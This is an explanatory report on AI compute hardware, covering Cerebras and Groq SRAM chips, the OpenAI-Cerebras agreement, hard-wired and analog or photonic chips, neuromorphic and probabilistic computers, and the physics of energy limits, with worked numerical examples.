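Keeping the cache on the GPUs helps most with long conversations. NVIDIA's Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for about 660 caches of 31 gigabytes each if nothing else used the memory. A rack of LPUs has 128 gigabytes, enough for four such caches.

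Cerebras has also begun to split the work. It processes prompts on AMD GPUs and is working with Amazon to do the same on Trainium. Sending a 31-gigabyte cache to a WSE-3 over its 150-gigabyte-per-second link takes about 0.2 seconds, enough time for a wafer to generate 400 tokens at its usual speed. The CS-4 halves that delay, and models with compressed caches reduce it much further. Cerebras expects up to five times as many tokens per megawatt from combining its systems with GPUs, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026), but this is the seller's forecast.

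A buyer has to choose the ratio of GPUs to SRAM chips in advance, and the best ratio changes. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, increased the share of work spent generating text. Coding agents then reduced the work of processing prompts, because they can reuse caches from earlier steps. ServeTheHome notes that NVIDIA sells the LPU racks as an optional addition and prescribes no ratio. Operators with only GPUs don't face this choice. Xiaomi and Z.ai, for example, offer fast services by running TileRT on GPUs that they could quickly switch to other work.

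### The Groq licence and the OpenAI agreement

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion and hired much of its staff. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* reports that Nvidia did this because GPUs are best at high total output, while Groq's LPUs are designed only for generating tokens with very little delay. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that the LPU racks were in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud company to adopt them. Groq still operates as a separate company and is installing the racks too.

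OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems, which Cerebras will install in stages through 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the value at more than $10 billion, but Cerebras later disclosed $24.6 billion of contracted work, nearly all of it for OpenAI. OpenAI has the option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts. It also lent Cerebras $1 billion and could come to own up to 12% of the company, so the contract is weaker evidence of the chip's merits than an ordinary purchase.

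*Cerebras Quartalszahlen* reports that by the end of September 2026 Cerebras had delivered less capacity to OpenAI than agreed, and that OpenAI has been earning credits for the delay since October. Cerebras blames a shortage of sites, grid connections and finished buildings rather than a shortage of chips. It says it has secured about 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027.

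Cerebras's revenue gives a rough idea of how much capacity is running. If $24.6 billion pays for 750 megawatts over three to four years, each megawatt brings in $8 million to $11 million per year. Cerebras earned $145 million from its cloud business in the third quarter, or $580 million at a yearly rate. If all of that came from OpenAI at this price, it would correspond to 50 to 70 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity in the agreement.

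Demand for Cerebras's chips seems to exceed supply. In August, OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a faster service for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but Cerebras lacked the capacity for a broad release, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). Microsoft and Oracle have since signed contracts too. Researchers outside these companies rarely use SRAM chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that papers published in 2026 will mention Groq's chips 264 times, Cerebras's 242 times and Nvidia's 44,715 times.

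### Do these chips add to the world's supply?

SRAM chips could add to compute supply without using HBM or CoWoS packaging, two of the scarcest inputs to a GPU. At 25 kilowatts each, OpenAI's entire 750 megawatts would power at most 30,000 WSE-3 wafers. The actual number would be lower because cooling and other equipment also need power.

| | 30,000 WSE-3 wafers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 240,000 H100e | 0.6% of 40 million H100e, the approximate total sold by September 2026 |
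| Memory bandwidth | 630 million TB/s | 8 to 9 times the HBM bandwidth of all AI chips shipped |
| Memory | 1.3 million GB | The same as 4,600 B300s |

A forecaster could therefore count the agreement as a negligible addition or as most of the world's memory bandwidth, depending on the unit. Neither is a good measure. Actual speeds are so far below the bandwidth ceiling that the second row means little, and the third row shows why the wafers couldn't take over the work of a large GPU fleet.

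Wafer supply is not yet a serious obstacle. Thirty thousand wafers over three years is 10,000 per year, and JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 per month in 2027. Cerebras also uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, while the worst shortages are at 3 and 2 nanometres. 3DTested reports that Samsung makes the LPU on a 4-nanometre process, in which case it would not use TSMC's wafer capacity.

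At a much larger scale, though, SRAM chips would waste silicon. By the yield estimate in the section on TSMC, one wafer makes 16 to 27 working GPUs the size of a B200, which provide about 40 to 68 H100e. A wafer made into a WSE-3 provides 8 H100e, or 16 at the CS-4's clock speed, and holds only 44 gigabytes. By Dylan Patel's figures for a gigawatt of Rubins, a DRAM wafer provides about 590 gigabytes of HBM, 13 times as much. Replacing HBM with SRAM across the industry would therefore end a memory shortage but cause a far worse shortage of logic wafers.

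SRAM cells have also nearly stopped shrinking. Cerebras's first wafer had 18 gigabytes of SRAM, its second 40 and its third 44, although the third used a newer process with much smaller logic transistors. SRAM cells in TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process are the same size as in its 5-nanometre process. If Cerebras used the whole wafer for memory, it would hold about 88 gigabytes, and the 1.6-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would still need ten wafers.

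Stacking is the most likely way to add memory capacity. Nvidia plans to bond extra SRAM onto its next LPU, the LP40. Cerebras has shown a concept in which it bonds a wafer of DRAM onto the processor, but the two full wafers have to stay aligned while they heat up and expand. If this worked, Cerebras would need DRAM wafers from the memory makers. Its present systems already use some of that supply, since each comes with a server that holds 6 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. Higher memory prices helped raise the cost of a system's parts from $350,000 to $450,000. The processor wafer accounts for about $20,000 of that, excluding the special masks. The power supply, cooling and memory are much harder than the wafer to make cheaply in large numbers.

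For now, SRAM chips add some capacity for very fast text generation, and compete with GPUs mainly for electricity and buildings. They use both less efficiently by the usual measure. A Cerebras site provides about a quarter as many H100e per megawatt as Colossus 2, so an operator short of power should install SRAM chips only for customers who will pay for speed.

### Chips built for one kind of model, or for one model

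Some start-ups take specialisation further. Etched designs a chip that runs only transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all of today's language models. Taalas builds the weights of a particular model into the chip's circuits. The chip never has to load those weights from memory, so it mostly avoids the delay that makes a GPU slow for one user.

A hard-wired chip still needs memory for the cache, which is different for every user and changes with each token. The cache for one long conversation with Llama 3 70B takes 31 gigabytes, so a hard-wired version of the model would need a great deal of HBM or SRAM. Hard-wiring a large model would also take a lot of silicon. Even if one transistor could represent a whole weight, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need as many transistors as eight B200s.

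The greater risk is that the model becomes obsolete. An owner can keep a GPU busy for perhaps five years by running newer models on it, while a hard-wired chip is useful only as long as people want its model. Suppose such a chip does ten times as much work per year as a GPU of the same price. If customers use its model for a year, the chip does twice as much work as the GPU does in five years, but if they use it for only six months, the two do the same amount. Any delay between finishing the model and delivering the chips shortens the time the chip is useful.

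Recent experience suggests that a model could become outdated within six months. Cerebras has withdrawn Llama 70B and 405B from its cloud, and SemiAnalysis stopped testing GLM-5.1 in its main benchmark when a newer generation replaced it. Xie, Nanos and Kan expect a 120-billion-parameter model to match GPT-5.5 within a year, which would make today's models of that size hard to sell. But the engineers who stayed with Opus 4.6 show that an outdated model can keep its customers for a while if it is much faster. Hard-wired chips would suit narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where a model may remain good enough for years.

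A chip that runs any transformer is more likely to stay useful, but transformer designs differ a lot. Developers keep changing how models compress their caches, select which earlier tokens to use, and divide work among experts. Etched may have to make a new chip after such a change if it has built the old method into its circuits.

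## Computing with light and with analog memory

GPUs, TPUs and SRAM chips multiply numbers with transistors that switch between 0 and 1. An analog chip instead gets the product from a physical process, such as a current flowing through a memory cell or a beam of light passing through a filter. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in a neural network, so a much more efficient way to do it would be valuable. Designers of these chips project efficiencies up to a hundred times a GPU's, but the efficiencies they have reported for working chips range from about a third of a GPU's to about twice.

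### Adding currents in a grid of memory cells

An analog memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, or how easily it lets current through. IBM uses phase-change memory, which is made from a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. A pulse of heat can leave a cell anywhere between the two.

The cells sit where horizontal and vertical wires cross, and the chip applies each input number to a row as a voltage. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* explains that each cell multiplies because the current through it is the voltage times the conductance (Ohm's law), and that the currents from all the cells in a column add up in the shared wire (Kirchhoff's law).

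In the TPU example, the top row of weights is 1 and 2, the bottom row is 3 and 4, and the first token's inputs are 5 and 6. To do the same calculation in analog memory, let one unit of weight be 10 microsiemens of conductance and one unit of input be 0.1 volts.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row, 0.5 volts | 0.5 × 10 = 5 microamps | 0.5 × 20 = 10 microamps |
| Bottom row, 0.6 volts | 0.6 × 30 = 18 microamps | 0.6 × 40 = 24 microamps |
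| Current leaving the column | 23 microamps | 34 microamps |

The results, 23 and 34, match those of the systolic array. The grid does all the multiplications and additions at once, and the weights never move. A conductance can't be negative, so designers typically store a negative weight in a second cell and subtract its current.

Real cells are imprecise. If the cell meant to hold 30 microsiemens ends up at 28.5, the first column gives 22.1 instead of 23. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes: programming a cell leaves it slightly off target, each reading adds random noise, and the conductance of phase-change cells falls over time. The grid also needs a digital-to-analog converter on every row to produce the voltages, and analog-to-digital converters to measure the column currents.

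### Multiplying with light

In the simplest optical method, the brightness of a beam represents an input, and the share of the light that a modulator lets through represents a weight. A beam of brightness 6 passing through a modulator set to 50% comes out at 3. A photodetector that collects several such beams adds up their brightness.

An interferometer does the same job by splitting a beam into two paths, delaying one of them slightly and joining them again. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves out of step cancel:

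light leaving = light entering × cos²(phase difference ÷ 2)

A phase difference of 120 degrees lets a quarter of the light through, so the device multiplies by 0.25. A mesh of interferometers can multiply by a table of weights. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes an early demonstration in which such a mesh recognised spoken vowels. In another, light passed through a stack of 3D-printed layers that sorted handwritten digits. That device needed almost no energy to compute, but its weights were fixed once it was printed.

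Brightness can't be negative either. Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, solve this with a piece of school algebra:

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

The DUET chip drives one light path with the sum of two numbers and another with their difference. Each path responds to the square of its signal, so subtracting the second output from the first gives a result proportional to the product, with the correct sign. For 5 and −3, the calculation is 2² − 8² = −60, which is four times the product, −15.

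Light can carry new inputs through a circuit billions of times per second, and beams of different colours can share a path. But optical parts are large. The founder of the start-up Neurophos told The Register that a standard silicon modulator is about 2 millimetres long (Jacobs, *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*).

### What conversion costs

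Both methods spend energy turning digital numbers into voltages or light and back again. A grid with n rows and n columns does n² multiplications and about as many additions in one pass, but needs only n conversions on the way in and n on the way out:

energy per operation = (one input conversion + one output conversion) ÷ 2n + (energy in one cell) ÷ 2

The next table assumes that a pair of 8-bit conversions takes 2 picojoules, that each extra bit doubles this, and that a cell uses 0.02 picojoules per multiplication. For comparison, an Nvidia B200 at full speed uses about 0.22 picojoules per 8-bit operation, including its memory and links.

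| Grid | 4 bits | 8 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 0.014 pJ | 0.073 pJ | 1.01 pJ |
| 256 by 256 | 0.010 pJ | 0.014 pJ | 0.073 pJ |
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 0.010 pJ | 0.011 pJ | 0.026 pJ |

Each conversion uses 16 times as much energy at 12 bits as at 8, so the grid has to be 16 times as wide to keep the energy per operation the same. Patel and Singh cite a study of transformers on optical hardware that found the same pattern, with savings mainly for large models and large batches. Staff of the photonic-chip company Xizhi also report that efficiency improves rapidly as systems grow (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026, *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*).

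The assumption about precision may be too favorable to optical computing. Photons arrive at random, so a detector that receives N photons on average typically counts about √N too many or too few. Distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes about 65,000 photons, and each extra bit quadruples that number. With infrared light, the energy required is only 0.008 picojoules at 8 bits, but 2 picojoules at 12 bits.

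Larger grids also make the output harder to measure. A sum of 256 products can be up to 256 times as large as one product, so a converter with a fixed number of levels misses small differences. To keep them all, the converter would need 8 more bits, which would take 256 times as much energy and cancel the benefit of the larger grid. Neural networks usually don't need that much detail. The American company Lightmatter amplifies the signal before converting it, which preserves small differences but can cut off the largest values.

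### IBM's memory chips and models that tolerate noise

IBM's 2023 HERMES chip has about 16 million phase-change devices and has run a small neural network that captions photographs. Its basic block is a grid of 256 by 256 cells with 8-bit inputs and outputs (*The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing*). *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* reports that the chip performs 63.1 trillion operations per second, at an efficiency of 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt. That is about twice the efficiency of a B200, which is rated at 4.5 trillion for 8-bit operations. Nvidia's digital test chip, a fairer comparison because it is also a laboratory chip, reached 95.6 trillion at 4 bits.

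Another IBM chip from 2023 ran a larger network, a speech transcription model with 45 million weights. The model used more than 140 million memory devices, about three per weight. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* notes that the chip lacks the digital computing cores and SRAM that a product would need. Efficiency figures for such a chip therefore leave out part of the work a product would do.

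Language models are harder because small errors pass through many layers. Büchel and colleagues adapted two of them, Phi-3-mini with over 3 billion weights and Llama-3.2-1B, by adding random errors to the weights during training. The errors were typically 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each column. A model trained this way learns not to depend on exact weights. The original model generated the training text, and 20 billion tokens were enough, which is less than 1% of what its developers had used.

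With realistic noise added, the adapted models performed about as well as ordinary models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. Büchel and colleagues simulated the noise based on measurements of real devices, so the result does not measure the performance of an actual chip. They also assumed that digital circuits would do the attention calculations at 16 bits.

The tolerance to noise has limits. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) tested an adapted Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The model scored 78.9% without noise, 75.3% at a noise level of 4% and 67.7% at 6.7%. With noise modelled on freshly programmed phase-change memory, it scored 76.2%, but that figure excludes drift.

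The most relevant result of 2026 for language models comes from a cluster of 16 analog chips with flash memory. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over several rounds. An ordinary model can't revise a token once it is written, so an error caused by noise affects everything after it. A diffusion model can postpone uncertain tokens until more of the text is clear. In the tests, diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights as ordinary models did.

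Feng and colleagues call their measurements "hybrid", which suggests that the chips did only part of the computation. The result concerns accuracy rather than energy, and the extra rounds use up some of whatever energy the analog hardware saves. Still, the result suggests a way around the precision problem without better cells. Text diffusion is also one of the designs that may run poorly on GPUs, so analog chips could suit models that developers have less reason to build for today's hardware.

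### Photonic processors from Lightmatter and Microsoft

Lightmatter has run the most demanding neural networks on a processor that computes with light. The processor, described in *Nature* in 2025, ran the image model ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic, without retraining the models. But even the largest original version of BERT had only 340 million weights, about 1/200 as many as Llama 3 70B.

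The processor has four optical cores of 128 by 128 multipliers (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). It does 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale factor. It uses 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, which works out to about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. That figure covers the package of six chips but not the server around it. A B200 is rated at about 2.3 trillion operations per second per watt in its own 16-bit format, nearly three times as much.

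The optical cores also need almost 30 times as much chip area as a B200 for the same 16-bit speed, based on the dimensions Dumé gives. Lightmatter's team says that one die could hold 512 by 512 multipliers, 16 times as many as now. But the current cores hold only 65,536 weights at a time, so Llama 3 70B's weights would have to pass through them in over a million loads. Those weights would come from ordinary memory, which already limits GPUs when they generate text.

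Microsoft tried to avoid most of the conversions. In its analog optical computer, 16 tiny lamps shine through a panel of adjustable pixels onto 16 detectors. Analog electronics process the result and feed it back to the lamps, and the signal goes round about every 20 nanoseconds without becoming digital. The system repeats a simple update:

new state = α × old state + β × weights × tanh(old state) + input

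It stops when the state no longer changes. The repetition also reduces errors caused by noise. In a simpler loop that halves a number and adds 1, the number settles at 2. If noise pushes it to 2.4, the next values are 2.2 and 2.1.

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that classified small pictures of digits and clothes. Its optics have 256 weights with 9-bit precision, or 4,096 when the machine works through 16 blocks in turn. In the 256-weight version, digital layers before and after the optics held about 12,700 more weights, 98% of the total. The optics settled in about 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers measured the output for 6,400 nanoseconds to average out noise.

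Their projection of 500 trillion operations per second per watt is for a future machine with 100 million weights in 25 modules. It assumes the lamps and detectors run at 2 gigahertz, about ten times the speed of the present lamps, and that each pixel holds a weight. At the same density, Llama 3 70B would need 17,500 modules drawing 560 kilowatts in total. The design suits only models that apply the same weights many times, which today's leading language models don't do.

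The photonic chips of 2026 are closer to general use but still tiny. DUET generated content with a transformer, and in a separate test its cells multiplied lists of four numbers with an error of about 1%. Its modulators work by heating, so it can take only 12,500 new inputs per second. At that rate, a single cell would need about a minute to apply one nine-number filter to the 336-by-252-pixel photograph in its image test.

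In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) put a complete photonic system with nine inputs and three outputs into a standard rack unit. *Photonic sequential logic circuits for stateful intelligence* (2026) describes optical circuits that keep a memory of earlier inputs. These circuits raised a drone's success rate at avoiding obstacles by 57 percentage points to 97.7%, and also ran a small generative language model.

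| System | Precision | Trillion operations per second per watt | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM HERMES | 8-bit inputs and outputs | 9.8 | The chip |
| Lightmatter | 16-bit with shared scale factors | 0.8 | The six-chip package |
| Microsoft | 8-bit | 500 | Estimate for a future machine |
| DUET | About 1% error in tests | 9.5 | Projection for a larger chip with fixed weights |
| Nvidia B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 | Rating for the GPU with its memory |

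When both sets of numbers keep changing, as they do in attention, DUET's projection falls to 4.6, the same as the B200's rating.

### Light that carries data between chips

Data centres already use light to move data. An optical link turns electrical signals into light at one end and back at the other, while the GPUs still do all the arithmetic. In the simplest links, the detector only has to distinguish bright from dark, so it needs little of the precision that makes optical computing difficult. Huawei's CloudMatrix depends on thousands of optical links.

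Most optical links use plug-in modules at the edge of a circuit board. Electrical signals must first cross the board, which takes more energy as data rates rise. Co-packaged optics puts the converter between electrical and optical signals in the same package as the processor or switch, so the electrical signals travel only millimetres. Nvidia's Rubin platform already uses photonic network switches, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia’ya optik rakip*.

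Lightmatter sells a product of this kind called Passage. Patel and Singh list a version with 114 terabits per second of optical bandwidth. That is about 14 terabytes per second, eight times what a Blackwell GPU can send and receive over NVLink. Lightmatter showed four racks of production hardware in 2025, according to its *Building What Comes Next*. In the article presenting its photonic processor, the company also calls connecting millions of chips the problem to solve today. Lightmatter has a working optical processor but has put its commercial effort into links, which is good evidence that links are the use that is ready.

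Switches can be optical too. Google's switches have 136 ports and use small mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another without converting it into an electrical signal. PsiQuantum, a quantum-computing company, has built a chip-based switch that loses less light than its rivals but has only eight ports (Downing (2026), in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*).

Better links between chips could increase the useful supply of compute without a new kind of processor. The 72-GPU groups that did well in SemiAnalysis' tests can't grow much beyond a rack, because copper cables carry data fast enough only over short distances. Optical links would let operators build larger groups, though the gain depends on how much data the GPUs have to exchange for a given model.

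### From a laboratory chip to a share of supply

Analog memory is poorly suited to training because training makes many tiny changes to the weights, and each memory cell has a limited number of states. If a cell has 64 levels, each step is about 1.6% of its range, so a change of 0.1% has no effect. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, add up small changes until they are large enough to write, but they keep the original weights fixed and train only small tables added to the model. Developers would still need GPUs or TPUs to train the original model.

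Storage is the main obstacle for inference. Llama 3 70B would fill about 4,400 HERMES chips at one device per weight, and nearly 14,000 at the three devices per weight used in IBM's speech chip. Denser memory could reduce the number of chips needed. Büchel and colleagues point to designs that stack cells in layers, as flash memory does, and cite an estimate that these could be up to a thousand times as efficient as GPUs on mixture-of-experts models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that the earlier analog studies of language models it reviews covered models with only 1 to 3 billion weights, far fewer than such models usually have.

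The key-value cache would remain a problem even then, as it does for hard-wired chips. In a long coding conversation with Llama 3 70B, a GPU reads 70 gigabytes of weights and 31 gigabytes of cache for each new token. Analog memory would remove only the need to read the weights, so text generation limited by memory bandwidth would be at most 3.3 times as fast. The gain shrinks when many users share each reading of the weights. Analog memory therefore looks more promising for phones and other single-user devices than for data centres.

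Software is less of a barrier than for some unfamiliar chips, because Lightmatter's and Meyer's systems both accept models written in PyTorch, the standard AI framework. But noise differs from chip to chip, so a model may not behave identically on all of them. Lightmatter's processor also has to keep about a million optical parts stable as the temperature changes.

If these problems were solved, analog chips could add to supply without using the scarcest wafers. IBM's chips use a 14-nanometre process and the flash cluster a 28-nanometre one. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes analog memory and photonic links in a ten-year plan to make AI a thousand times as efficient. At the present rate of improvement, 40% per year, efficiency would rise only 29-fold in that time. The plan is a call for research and doesn't show that new hardware will make up the difference.

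Neurophos has the most ambitious commercial plan for optical computing. It says its modulators are 10,000 times smaller than standard ones, which lets it fit a 1,000-by-1,000 grid on a die and run it at 56 gigahertz. The company claims 470,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, more than nine times Rubin's rating, at 1 to 2 kilowatts. The chip's two dies, with one grid each, would do about 224,000 trillion by the usual count of two operations per multiply-add, so it isn't clear where the rest comes from. Most of the power goes into signal conversion.

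The chip is also meant to have 768 gigabytes of HBM, so the memory shortage would affect it too. If that memory delivered 20 terabytes per second, about as much as Rubin's, the chip would have to process around 5,900 tokens together to use its full computing capacity. Neurophos therefore plans to use it for prefill, alongside GPUs that generate the answers.

Engineers are still testing Neurophos's proof-of-concept chip. TechRadar's *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing* reports that the company doesn't expect full production until mid-2028, and that the first shipments will number in the thousands. If 5,000 chips performed as claimed, they would provide about 600,000 H100e. If the industry stayed on trend, it would sell over 200 million H100e in 2028, so Neurophos would supply about 0.3% of that year's new capacity.

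## Neuromorphic, probabilistic, reversible and quantum computers

Analog and optical chips still run a neural network as a series of matrix multiplications. The designs in this section change more than how a chip multiplies. Neuromorphic computers stay idle until a signal arrives, probabilistic computers compute with random bits, reversible computers avoid erasing information, and quantum computers use quantum states. The largest language model that researchers ran on one of these machines in the experiments below had 370 million weights, about 1/190 as many as Llama 3 70B.

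### Loihi 2: neurons that send a message only when they fire

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which add up the signals they receive and fire a short pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and signals of 4, 3 and 5 arrive, the cell does nothing after the first two and fires after the third. A cell that doesn't fire sends nothing, so the cells connected to it have nothing to process.

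Intel's research chip Loihi 2 does this with ordinary digital transistors. It has 120 small cores, and each keeps its neurons' weights and current values in its own memory. Its messages can carry whole numbers as well as simple spikes, and the chip skips any message or weight that is zero. Skipping zeros in irregular positions has no net benefit on a GPU, but Intel designed Loihi 2 for it.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a non-transformer language model with 370 million weights on 24 of these chips. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the chip adds, subtracts or skips each input instead of multiplying. In place of attention, the model keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, which it updates with every token. It therefore needs no growing key-value cache, and each token takes no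 more computation in a long text than in a short one.

The table compares systems serving a single user with texts of 8,000 tokens.

| Chip and model | Tokens per second, writing | Energy per token, writing | Energy per token, reading a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370M model without attention | 41.5 | 0.41 J | 3.7 mJ |
| Nvidia Jetson (a small GPU), 400M transformer | 15.2 | 0.81 J | 7.6 mJ |
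| Nvidia H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 13.2 | 9.9 J | 1.4 mJ |
| Nvidia H100, 370M transformer | 21.3 | 6.8 J | 4.3 mJ |

Loihi 2 was 2.7 times as fast as the Jetson and used half the energy. The two chips ran different models, so part of the gain may come from the model rather than the chip.

The H100 used a lot of energy per token when generating text because it was mostly idle. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times per second. It produced 13 tokens per second, or 0.3% of what its memory bandwidth allows. When it was busy reading a long prompt, the H100 used less than half as much energy per token as Loihi 2 on the same model. Data centres keep their GPUs busy by serving many users at once, so these results favour neuromorphic chips mainly in phones, robots and other devices with one user.

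Loihi 2 has room to improve, because only one of the 24 chips works at a time during text generation while the others still draw power. However, Abreu and colleagues left out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, and the output layer alone would need seven more chips.

The model was also weak, averaging 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score about 33%, and a transformer of the same size scored 41.1%. At the same number of weights per chip, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 4,500 chips, four times as many as the largest Loihi 2 system has.

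### Extropic: computing with random bits

An ordinary chip uses enough energy per bit that electrical noise almost never flips one. The American start-up Extropic makes use of the noise instead. Its basic circuit, a probabilistic bit or pbit, switches at random between −1 and +1, and an input voltage sets how often it is +1. In a grid of pbits, that voltage depends on the neighbours:

input = sum of (connection strength × neighbour's value)

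chance of +1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × input))

Suppose a pbit has two neighbours, each with a connection strength of 0.5. If both are +1, the input is 1 and the pbit is +1 about 88% of the time. If one is +1 and the other is −1, the input is 0 and the pbit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Training sets the connection strengths so that patterns like those in the training data come up often. To generate an image, the chip updates all the pbits many times and reads out the result.

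Earlier machines of this kind tended to get stuck on one kind of image. If the training pictures show dogs and aeroplanes, a grid that has settled on a dog must pass through many unlikely patterns to reach an aeroplane. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* by chaining up to eight grids. Each grid removes some of the noise from the image, so no single grid has to represent all the pictures.

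They estimate that such a chip would generate an image with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The energy for one image is

steps × updates per step × pbits × energy per update = 8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 femtojoules = 20 nanojoules

Extropic had built and measured only the circuit that produces the random bits. The rest of the 2-femtojoule estimate comes from physical models of the wiring, the clock and the circuits that set the voltages. The images came from a simulation on GPUs. Jelinčič and colleagues assumed that the GPU reaches the efficiency on its datasheet, which favors the GPU.

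A larger weakness is that the test used only small pictures of clothes in which every pixel was either black or white. For small colour photographs, the researchers had to add an ordinary neural network to translate between pictures and pbits. The combination matched a conventional image generator whose network was about ten times as large, so the estimated energy saving fell from 10,000-fold to roughly 10-fold. Larger grids also stopped helping unless each pbit had more connections, which are hard to fit on a chip.

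Extropic has since designed a much larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbours. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) gives Z1's power consumption as under one watt and announces early access in 2027. Z1's predecessor, X0, has reached a few early users, but Extropic (2025) called it too small to be commercially useful.

Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claims that Z1 could run transformer-like language models with over 100 times less energy than an H100. Averaging many readings of a pbit gives a number between −1 and 1, so a group of pbits can act as a small part of a neural network. A conventional programmable chip does the remaining arithmetic. The paper projects 0.29 microjoules per token, excluding the last step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Extropic gives 136 microjoules with that step included.

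The H100 figures also omit the last step. The next table includes it for both, assuming a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 512 numbers per token.

| H100 utilisation | H100, without last step | Z1 system, without last step | H100, with last step | Z1 system, with last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 µJ | 0.29 µJ | 132 µJ | 136 µJ |
| 50% | 8.2 µJ | 0.29 µJ | 26 µJ | 136 µJ |

For the complete model, the projected advantage disappears. Extropic could run the last step on a GPU, but that step accounts for about 69% of the operations in this tiny model, so the saving could not exceed about 31%. In a large model, the last step is only a few percent of the work, so this approach could preserve much more of the advantage.

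Nobody has shown that these models work well at a larger size. Each output in the Z1 version depends on only four inputs, while an ordinary transformer would use hundreds or thousands. Extropic extrapolates that the design would need about ten times as much training compute as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to match it. The largest training runs so far have used about a fiftieth of that amount.

Capacity is another limit. Each weight takes four connections, so one Z1 can hold at most about 530,000 weights. The billion-pbit cluster that Extropic plans for 2027 would have about 3,700 chips and hold 2 billion weights. A model with 70 billion weights would need over 130,000 chips.

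The chips could come from factories that AI companies don't already compete for. Extropic (2026) says it can use older manufacturing processes, and the US Department of Commerce has signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to $75 million to help it do so in the United States.

### Landauer's limit and Vaire's reversible chip

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information, however its designers build it. The minimum is

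energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary logic constantly erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and the gate keeps no record of which one did.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. An Nvidia B200 uses about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 4-bit operation, including its memory and links. If an operation involves 300 transistor switches, the middle value in Ho and colleagues' study of conventional chips, each switch accounts for 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 130,000 times the minimum. Even the most efficient conventional transistors in that study would use about 60 times the minimum.

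Most of the avoidable loss comes from sudden changes of voltage. When a chip switches a wire abruptly, it loses half of capacitance × voltage² as heat. If the voltage rises gradually, the loss is much smaller:

energy lost = capacitance × voltage² × (resistance × capacitance ÷ switching time)

If the switching time is 20 times resistance × capacitance, the energy lost is a twentieth of capacitance × voltage², or a tenth of the loss from abrupt switching. Doubling the switching time halves the loss, so a chip has to run slowly to recover most of its energy.

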